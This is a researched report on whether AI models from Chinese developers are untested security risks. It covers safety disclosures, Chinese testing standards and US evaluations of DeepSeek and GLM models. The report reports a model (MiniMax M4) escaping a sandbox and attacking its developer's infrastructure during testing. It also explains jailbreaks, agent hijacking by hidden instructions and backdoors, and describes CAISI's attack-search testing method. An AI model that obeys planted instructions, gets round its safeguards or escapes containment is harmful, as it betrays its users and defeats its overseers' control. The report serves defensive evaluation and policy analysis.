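# Security risks of AI models from foreign developers and national testing standards

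## What does it mean to call a foreign AI model an untested security risk?

A foreign AI model is one whose developer is based outside the country of the user or government concerned. Some governments argue that such models, especially Chinese ones, reach the public without rigorous safety testing, that this threatens national security, and that government tests should determine which of them to trust. The US Department of Commerce compared Chinese and American models in an evaluation published in September 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

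American models are also foreign to a hospital in Brazil or a ministry in India, and the same questions apply to them. But most of the published evidence concerns Chinese models that American and British officials have tested.

Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a hedge fund, makes the models of the same name. Moonshot AI, a startup, makes the Kimi series. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM series. Alibaba, the retail and cloud-computing conglomerate, makes Qwen.

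The two main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing body and is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, evaluates advanced models for the British government.

### Open-weight and closed models

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model responds well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Users can access a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Some releases fall between the two, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes model release as a gradient, with different licences even among downloadable models.

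An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers publish the weights but keep the training data or code private. Outsiders can then run the model without knowing what went into it. The paper also stresses that nobody can recall published weights, because copies circulate indefinitely, and that licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce.

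Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, according to The Decoder, while the American models at the frontier are closed. As a result, complaints about open weights are easily mistaken for complaints about China. However, the American companies OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma) and Nvidia (Nemotron) also publish open-weight models.

### Why the question became urgent

DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, on mathematical and scientific problems at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, records that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, though he notes that companies were also reporting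 earnings at the time.

CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and the end of September 2025. Download counts don't measure how much the models are used, and not every capable Chinese model spreads like this. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that a month after Moonshot released that model in November 2025, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

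Chinese models then got better. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared that estimate with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. According to Taboga, K3 ranked third overall on a composite index of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The index does not measure hacking skill, so the ranking does not refute Amodei, but it made the American lead look less secure.

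How much do companies outside China use these models? The answer depends heavily on whether one counts text or money.

For text models, usage data is available from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that it handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, of which the six Chinese models in its top nine accounted for 111 trillion and the three American ones for 19 trillion. A year earlier, the top nine included only one Chinese model. American companies have also shifted towards Chinese models, which took 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, according to Quartz (2026). By July the share was about 58%, after briefly reaching 63%, according to 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

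OpenRouter is a skewed sample, however. Its figures leave out what developers sell directly, what the big cloud platforms serve, and what companies run on their own machines. Its customers can also switch models easily, so they are more likely to choose a model for its low price than a bank with a three-year contract is.

Spending looks very different. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on enterprise purchasing, put open-weight models (it calls them open-source) at 19% of enterprise usage but only 4% of spending. Citing the same study, 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reported that Chinese models took 89% of American enterprises' open-weight spending, with Kimi alone at 61%. The study drew on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Chinese models therefore receive about 3.6% of what these companies spend on models (89% of 4%). Menlo is an investor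 in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but other data point in the same direction.

Ramp, which tracks its customers' business spending, uses payments to model-serving platforms as a rough proxy for the adoption of Chinese and open-weight models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI paid such a platform in June 2026, and that 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The share paying such a platform was 6.1% in July, according to Fortune (2026). Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reported that 44.8% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October.

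Most likely, a fairly small group of heavy users sends large volumes of low-cost work to Chinese models and still pays American developers for the difficult work, which would fall short of a takeover of the market. For security, though, the volume probably matters more than the money, because much of it comes from agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, files and code. An agent with access to a company's files can do damage that a chatbot cannot, and agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

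Governments build on these models too. The Decoder reports that Singapore's national AI programme is developing its flagship model from Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to cloud customers in Africa.

### What can go wrong

Four terms cover most of the trouble that testers look for.

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Model-level safeguards are part of the model itself. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse when a user asks for a fake bank email that will trick pensioners out of their passwords. System-level safeguards operate around the model, such as a filter that scans each answer before the user sees it. This difference is important for open-weight models because a download contains only the model-level safeguards.

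A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, if a model refuses to write a fake email from a bank, a user might ask it for a scene in a novel in which a swindler reads his best email aloud. The jailbreak has worked if the scene contains a usable email.

In agent hijacking, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads. Suppose an office worker lets an agent sort her inbox, and one message contains a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to forward all password-reset emails to an outside address. The agent reads the line and follows it. In CAISI's simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

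A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, a coding model could normally write secure programs but insert a vulnerability that an intruder could exploit when a prompt mentions a certain ministry. An ordinary test would miss this unless the testers happened to use the trigger.

A model can have weak safeguards or be easy to hijack because its developer rushed or had different priorities, without any ill will, but someone has to plant a backdoor. Critics of foreign models often fail to distinguish carelessness from hostility, which require different evidence.

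### Three ways of using a foreign model

Which of these dangers a user faces depends on how she reaches the model.

The simplest way to use a foreign model is through the developer's own app or online service. Every prompt then goes to the developer's servers and is subject to the laws that bind the developer. Taboga cites three Chinese laws, on national intelligence, data security and cybersecurity, as requiring firms to cooperate with state intelligence. Data can also leak by mistake. Taboga mentions a 2026 case in which Kimi disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. The developer can also change the model at any time without telling anyone, but it can run system-level filters and close the accounts of people who abuse the service.

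The second way is through a third-party host, a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers and sells access. Prompts go to the host and need not reach the developer. Airbnb told CNBC that it makes limited use of Chinese open-weight models, and only through certified providers in the United States, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Several providers may offer the same model on a marketplace such as OpenRouter, so a firm that cares where its prompts go has to check which provider handles them. Changing the host doesn't change the weights, so a model that is easy to hijack on a server in China is just as easy to hijack on one in the United States, unless the host adds its own protection.

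Many people use a foreign model in this second way without choosing it. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Thomson Reuters built a model on Qwen, according to Yicai Global's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*.

The third way, self-hosting, means running the downloaded model on one's own or rented servers. Its main attraction for users with confidential information is that it keeps prompts away from the developer. But users must then supply their own filters and monitoring, and few organisations have the machines and staff to do that for a large model (K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters). Users may also weaken the model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did so merely by training a model further for their own purposes. Self-hosting also doesn't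 prevent a hijacked agent from sending files outside the organisation.

| Way of use | Who receives the prompts | Main dangers to the user | Who can cut off a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app or service | The developer | Leaked data, agent hijacking, hidden behaviour, unannounced changes | The developer |
| Third-party host | The host | Agent hijacking, hidden behaviour, leaks at the host | The host |
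| Self-hosting | Nobody outside, if the set-up is sound | Agent hijacking, hidden behaviour, missing filters | Nobody |

Hijacked agents, hidden behaviour and leaked data harm the person or organisation using the model, and that user can reduce the risk by choosing another model, another host or a tighter set-up. The last column covers attackers who use a model to write malware or run frauds, which harms other people, including those who have never used the model. A company that refuses to install Kimi K3 makes its own network no safer from a criminal abroad who has already downloaded the model, removed its refusals and started using it for attacks.

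The risks have different causes. Data may be exposed to a foreign state because of where the model comes from. Attackers can use the model outside the developer's control because its weights are open, and an equally capable open-weight model from California would serve them just as well. Susceptibility to hijacking depends on how well the developer trained and protected the model, not on its origin or open weights.

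### Four claims in one

"Untested security risk" packs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **These models get less testing.** This is a comparison, so it needs a fair partner: the tests that American developers run on models of similar ability. It also matters whether a Chinese developer ran no tests or ran them and published nothing.
2. **Less testing makes them more dangerous.** Testing reduces danger only if the developer repairs what the tests turn up. A weak model may do little harm untested, and a strong one may remain dangerous after a year of tests.
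3. **The danger reaches national security.** A jailbroken chatbot that helps a teenager cheat in an exam does not. A hijacked agent inside a defence contractor might, and so might a model that lets mediocre hackers attack a power grid.
4. **A government testing standard would reduce it.** Such a standard is a set procedure, fixed or endorsed by a government, that lays down what to test, how, and who does it. For this claim to hold, the tests have to catch the dangers that matter, and somebody has to be able to act on the result, even when the weights are already on thousands of computers.

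A separate complaint, that a developer copied another company's model, often accompanies these four. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reported that the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July 2026 of covertly using an Anthropic model to build K3, and Beijing has called such accusations groundless. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Washington could impose sanctions over this kind of theft, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Copying is a dispute about property, and whether a model was copied does not determine whether it is secure.

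One of the four claims can likewise be true while another is false, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. This is evidence of weak safeguards, which is relevant to how dangerous the models are, but it does not show whether DeepSeek never tested the safeguards or tested them and released the models despite the results.

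## How much safety testing do Chinese developers do and publish?

Outsiders usually learn about a company's safety tests only if it publishes the results, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused or its score on a set of hacking tasks. American developers tend to publish these in a report called a system card. What companies publish is therefore much easier to study than what they test, and most of the evidence about Chinese developers is about what they publish.

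### The SemiAnalysis count

Critics most often cite a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story on the count, 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model. Only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

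That leaves 13 releases for which the company disclosed something about safety, but no result that the researchers could tie to the model. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch. Late results are of limited use for open-weight models, because people have already downloaded the weights by then.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies' 857 releases average about 95 each in under six years. No company has produced 95 flagship models, but developers often publish one model in many sizes and versions. If a company releases a family of eight models and publishes a safety result for only the largest, it scores 12.5% on this count, while a company that releases one model and publishes a result for it scores 100%. Counting every version has some merit, since a small version may refuse harmful requests less reliably than a large one, but it also gives an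 obscure model from 2021 the same weight as Kimi K3.

A fairer count would include only flagship releases. If only one release in five was a flagship, and all 31 results belonged to flagships, the share would be about 18%, which is five times the original share but still low.

Two further limits matter more for the claim that Chinese models get less testing. Companies could have run tests privately, as China Economic Review notes, and SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies. Nobody seems to have published the same count for American developers, who also release small variants and said little about safety in 2021. The 3.6% figure therefore doesn't show how Chinese developers compare with American ones, although people often quote it as if it did.

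The closest thing to a comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight and concrete safeguards, and that the rest of the industry was far behind on basic transparency. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had by then all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers a company tests for and how it will act on the results. The institute complained that some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

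American disclosures also have an obvious weakness, because the companies choose much of what to disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI makes the final decision about which parts of an outside tester's report appear in its system cards. American developers still very probably publish more than Chinese ones. Legal requirements may be part of the reason, since the five companies updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

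### Z.ai before and after GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares the developer's own results with CAISI's by topic. Z.ai had reported the model's performance in coding, mathematics and science, and had called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. It had reported nothing on cyber capability, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards.

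This is cleaner evidence than the SemiAnalysis count. It concerns one flagship model, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Z.ai published the scores that help sell the model and left out those that bear on security. It may still have run security tests without publishing them. CAISI found the model probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, which would be a little surprising if nobody at Z.ai had worked on preventing hijacking.

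When Z.ai launched its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, it offered the model through its own service immediately but withheld the weights for about two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company said the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities warranted the delay. Z.ai also published cyber scores this time. In its own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms flaws in source code. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on hardened software.

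The older model's score allows a rough check on Z.ai's honesty. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own version of ExploitBench in the summer and got 21.4%, three points from Z.ai's figure. The two set-ups were not identical, so a difference of that size is unremarkable, and the closeness of the scores gives some reason to believe the figures that Z.ai does publish.

The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to look for problems while it could still monitor use and cut off accounts, and it set a precedent among Chinese developers. But a capability score measures how much damage a model could do, not how well its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reported that Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published a report in September claiming that GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards and that users could easily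 get harmful content out of it. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai did real testing during the delay but made modest fixes at best. Z.ai also could not make people who host the weights themselves use any fixes.

### DeepSeek's policy and other disclosures

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but didn't publish a detailed safety evaluation of it until that September, in the supplement to an article in *Nature*. The company rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1 much higher when combined with a "risk control system", a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service but that wasn't included when people downloaded the model.

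China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, also raised doubts about the filter. It tried jailbreaks on DeepSeek's website, where the risk control system was presumably running, and succeeded in about five minutes. This was an informal trial by a few people and didn't measure an attack success rate, but a published result should hold up under this kind of check.

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) describes three types of test under the policy. Capability tests measure what a model can do, propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and mitigation tests measure whether the protections work. A model that can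 deceive people but does not tend to would raise concern in a capability test but not in a propensity test.

DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its website and paid service. For every model it plans to publish, it will run tests without the filters that surround its service, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This is the right approach, since testing with the filters on would make the weights look safer than they are.

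The policy then sorts unreleased models into three tiers in each area of risk, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* explains:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis of risk limits, protective measures, and approval by an ethics committee |
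| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | As well as committee approval, a written finding that the remaining risk is safely below the limit |

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

DeepSeek defined these tiers by comparison with other models, not by a fixed level of danger. Suppose a DeepSeek model is slightly better at hacking than any published model, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it can do as much harm as before. It is reasonable to argue, for any single release, that a weaker model adds little danger once attackers have a stronger one. But if every developer followed the same rule, each approved L2 release would raise the capability level below which other developers'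 models receive less scrutiny.

DeepSeek also enforces the policy on itself. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, and outside experts join only when DeepSeek invites them. The written finding for an L3 model is an internal record. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety requirements conflict with commercial interests, and the same doubt applies equally to American frameworks. DeepSeek adopted the policy only recently, so there is no record yet of the company holding back a model under it.

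MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, removed some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and will give them only to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. MiniMax disclosed that during evaluation and training M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, found serious unknown flaws in widely used code, escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attacked the company's own infrastructure. The company then strengthened its defences.

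The detail in this disclosure shows that the company has been testing its model, or at least watching it closely. The disclosure is also too alarming to have been published merely to look responsible. But foreign researchers cannot check it on the public version of the model, and only Chinese institutions will get the full version.

Less information is available about Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. Ma says that they have reportedly disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse, without giving details. These restrictions are safeguards rather than test results, so they are weak evidence of how thoroughly the companies looked for problems beforehand.

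### The tests that Chinese law requires

Chinese developers face compulsory testing. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require a company to have a generative AI service assessed and registered with the cyberspace regulator if it is offered to the public in China and could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot.

Developers and regulators work from a national standard in force since November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard grew out of a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. That document lists 31 risks and gives the numbers for testing a service against them:

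| What the developer tests | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a developer from passing by having its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably. Developers must also check samples of their training data for illegal and harmful material. CSET notes that the final standard adds much more detail on such matters, including procedures to keep personal information and unlicensed copyrighted works out of the data.

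The 31 risks fall into five categories. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, seven concern the rights of individuals, and two concern the accuracy and reliability of specialised services. The "core socialist values" category contains the political offences, such as inciting subversion, damaging the country's image and promoting separatism. It also contains terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which most Western companies prohibit too.

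The test requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each of the others. The political category, socialist values, is one of the first two and lists eight risks, so it accounts for at least 400 questions in a minimum bank of 2,000. Political content is a substantial part of the test, but the test as a whole is more than censorship.

The omissions matter more for national security abroad. None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone hack a network or make a biological weapon, and the required question sets don't measure whether an agent can be hijacked. A chatbot could pass every test in the table and still write a working exploit for anyone who asked. China Media Project asks why a country so intent on regulating AI does badly at something as basic as resisting jailbreaks, and a large part of the reason is probably that its regulators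 have been testing for other things.

The rules also apply to services, not to model weights. A company that offers a chatbot in China must register it, but uploading a model to a sharing site does not in itself count as offering a service to the Chinese public. Companies such as DeepSeek do both, so the model that a foreigner downloads often has a closely related version that passed the Chinese tests, but that version was tested as a service, with filters that the download lacks. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba found that the registration system is growing quickly, that developers find it opaque, and that its exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if nobody monitors them properly.

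Enforcement is uncertain even for registered services. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Courts might add some pressure. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that, under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Good test records would presumably help a developer show that it had taken care, but this incentive is weak when the victims are abroad and unlikely to sue in China.

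### What Chinese state institutes test

Chinese state bodies also test models themselves, though their work has received little attention abroad. The main one is CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two of DeepSeek's. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese writing about AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable risk", a category safer than low risk.

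CAICT, a Chinese state institute, rated eleven of fifteen Chinese models as medium or high risk, which does not look like a whitewash. But it anonymises most of its results, so a company choosing between Qwen and GLM usually cannot tell which models were rated as risky.

CAICT also runs a quarterly safety benchmark. According to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, it tested seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text against various attacks in the last quarter of 2024, and again did not publicly attribute scores to companies. The newsletter also found that the maintainers of another Chinese safety benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not added new models since January 2024.

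A third effort began in July 2026, when a research centre under the same ministry started recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. It plans to combine automated stress tests with human oversight and to cover six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. The new benchmark may therefore mostly help companies show that they comply with existing rules. But it would include jailbreaks and data leaks, which also matter to foreign users. The six areas do not include skill at hacking or biology.

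On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could close the largest gap in the present rules if they cover the publication of model weights, but there is no text yet.

In July, Beijing was also weighing limits on overseas access to China's best open models, Popa (2026) reported in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued that security comes from openness, not barriers. Policy analysts interviewed by Shen (2026) in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* thought the rules might change soon. Limiting access would keep some models from foreign attackers but also stop foreign testers from examining them.

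### Unpublished or untested?

The claim that Chinese developers publish few safety results is well supported. The SemiAnalysis percentage exaggerates the problem by counting minor variants, but CAISI also found a lack of published results when it looked at a single flagship model, and DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 came eight months late. The evidence for the comparison with American developers is weaker because nobody has counted both sides in the same way. Counting American and Chinese flagship models from 2025 and 2026, with the date of each safety result, would settle most of the comparison and would not take long.

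The claim that Chinese developers don't test their models is false as stated. Chinese law requires them to test their public services, Z.ai had outsiders examine GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, and MiniMax found out enough about M4 to restrict it. It is unclear whether they test thoroughly for the dangers that worry foreign governments, such as help with cyberattacks, and whether they did so at all before the summer of 2026. Most of the evidence that they do is recent and comes from the companies themselves.

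A hospital or ministry deciding whether to install a model can't use unpublished test results, so it makes little practical difference whether the developer kept its results private or never tested the model. The distinction matters a great deal for policy, though. If developers already have the results, a government could make a lot of progress by requiring them to publish, but if they don't, someone has to run the tests.

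## What do official tests find when they compare Chinese and American models?

In September 2025 CAISI published the first official comparison of Chinese and American models to cover security as well as ability. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The security tests measured how often an outsider could make an agent act against its user, and how often a user could get a model to help with something harmful. The DeepSeek models did badly on both. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ten months later, the results were much more mixed.

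### DeepSeek in 2025

In the hijacking test, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528 followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents built on the American frontier models, according to NIST. In the misuse test, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

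These figures are for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. A company that chose the most capable one, V3.1, would have ended up with a less secure model.

The "twelve times" figure means little without the underlying rates. Two news summaries of CAISI's full report give some of these rates: Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

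| What the model did | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to steal two-factor login codes after a hijacking attempt | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Sent phishing emails after a hijacking attempt | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
| Answered malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |

These rates are more useful to a buyer than the ratio. If the American models had tried to steal login codes in 8% of tests instead of 4%, the ratio in the first row would have dropped from about nine to under five, even though R1 would have been just as dangerous.

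A 4% success rate isn't safe either, because attackers can keep trying. If each malicious email independently had a 4% chance of working, an attacker who sent fifty would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but CAISI noted in earlier work on hijacking that testing repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review. Lutnick's conclusion about "relying on foreign AI" went well beyond those findings, since CAISI had tested models from only one foreign developer.

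### Eric Hartford's objections

Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is the most detailed attack on the evaluation, which it calls a political hit piece. Hartford makes "uncensored" AI models, so he has a stake in open weights and dislikes refusals. The US government also has a stake, since CAISI carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department used it to promote American products.

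**Private benchmarks.** CAISI built some of its tests with universities and other federal agencies and kept them private. Hartford complains that nobody can reproduce or verify the results. But a developer can train a model on published test questions, after which a high score means little. CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why private tests are useful, although it measured ability and not security. V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026) found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, on its own set, which included private tests. DeepSeek may simply have picked benchmarks on which V4 did well, rather than trained it on the questions, but either way its figures overstated V4's ability.

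So CAISI has a good reason for secrecy, but Hartford is right about the downside. Outsiders can check the jailbreak finding with their own prompts, and researchers have since got similar results on a newer DeepSeek model. Readers have to rely more on CAISI's word for the hijacking figures. CAISI could ease this problem by letting an outside body repeat its private tests.

Hartford asks why CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, three families of open models from outside China. He argues that open models generally have fewer safety layers than closed ones, and that CAISI therefore blamed DeepSeek for a weakness most open models share.

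DeepSeek's open weights might explain why it complied with 94% of jailbroken requests. CAISI's comparison included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, that could help test this explanation. But NIST's summary gives only averages for the American side and doesn't name the models behind each average, so it's unclear whether gpt-oss was in the security tests. Ticong reports that American models complied with 5% to 12% of jailbroken requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model resisted about as well as the closed ones, and openness can't explain DeepSeek's 94%. Hartford calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no measurements. Separate scores for gpt-oss would settle the question.

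Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, which might show that DeepSeek was going through a phase that American developers had already left behind. That would be of historical interest, but it would not help a company buying a model in 2025, because the company was not choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-3.

Hartford says that CAISI deliberately conflated DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to China, with self-hosted copies of the model, which don't. He says it did this by counting downloads while warning about national security. He invites readers to run the weights at home and monitor their network traffic, which he says will show that no data leaves.

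Hartford is right about privacy, but the hijacking and jailbreak results don't depend on where the prompts go. According to Ticong, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, so the results apply directly to the downloaded model. Hartford's home experiment would also not reveal the hijacking risk that CAISI measured, because a model running without tools has no email or files for a hijacker to misuse.

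Hartford also charges, more broadly, that the report was a policy document meant to discourage people from adopting Chinese models. CAISI's later work fits that aim poorly. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, and it published several results favourable to GLM-5.2. But CAISI is still biased in what it looks for. It has since been renamed, and its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers the capabilities of both American and adversary systems but mentions security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence only in relation to adversaries' systems. American models therefore tend to serve as the baseline in these security comparisons.

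### The hijacking test on GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 describes its hijacking test, HijackEval, in much more detail. In the test, a model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides an attack in this material and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, fully or in part.

CAISI tested twelve combinations of four attacker tasks and three delivery routes (an email, a calendar event or a document). It also collected 31 hijacking attacks that are publicly available online. For each model and combination, it found the most effective of the 31 on a development set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on a separate test set.

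The separate test set prevents luck from inflating the result. Even if all 31 attacks were equally weak, one would probably look good by chance on a small set of scenarios, and reporting its score on those same scenarios would exaggerate the danger. The procedure also resembles how a competent criminal would work, practising first on a copy of the model, which open weights make easy, and then using whatever worked best.

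None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

That is a good result, but Z.ai can train its model to resist attacks that are public. CAISI therefore ran a second stage, in which software searched for attacks tailored to each model. CAISI recorded how the success rate of the best attack grew as the software tried more candidates, and took the median of five runs. GLM-5.2 resisted attack for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the American closed ones.

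This second stage tested only one attacker task and one route, so the ranking rests on narrow evidence. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" harder to hijack than other open-weight models. A model that resists malicious calendar entries could be weaker against malicious documents, and this stage would not detect that.

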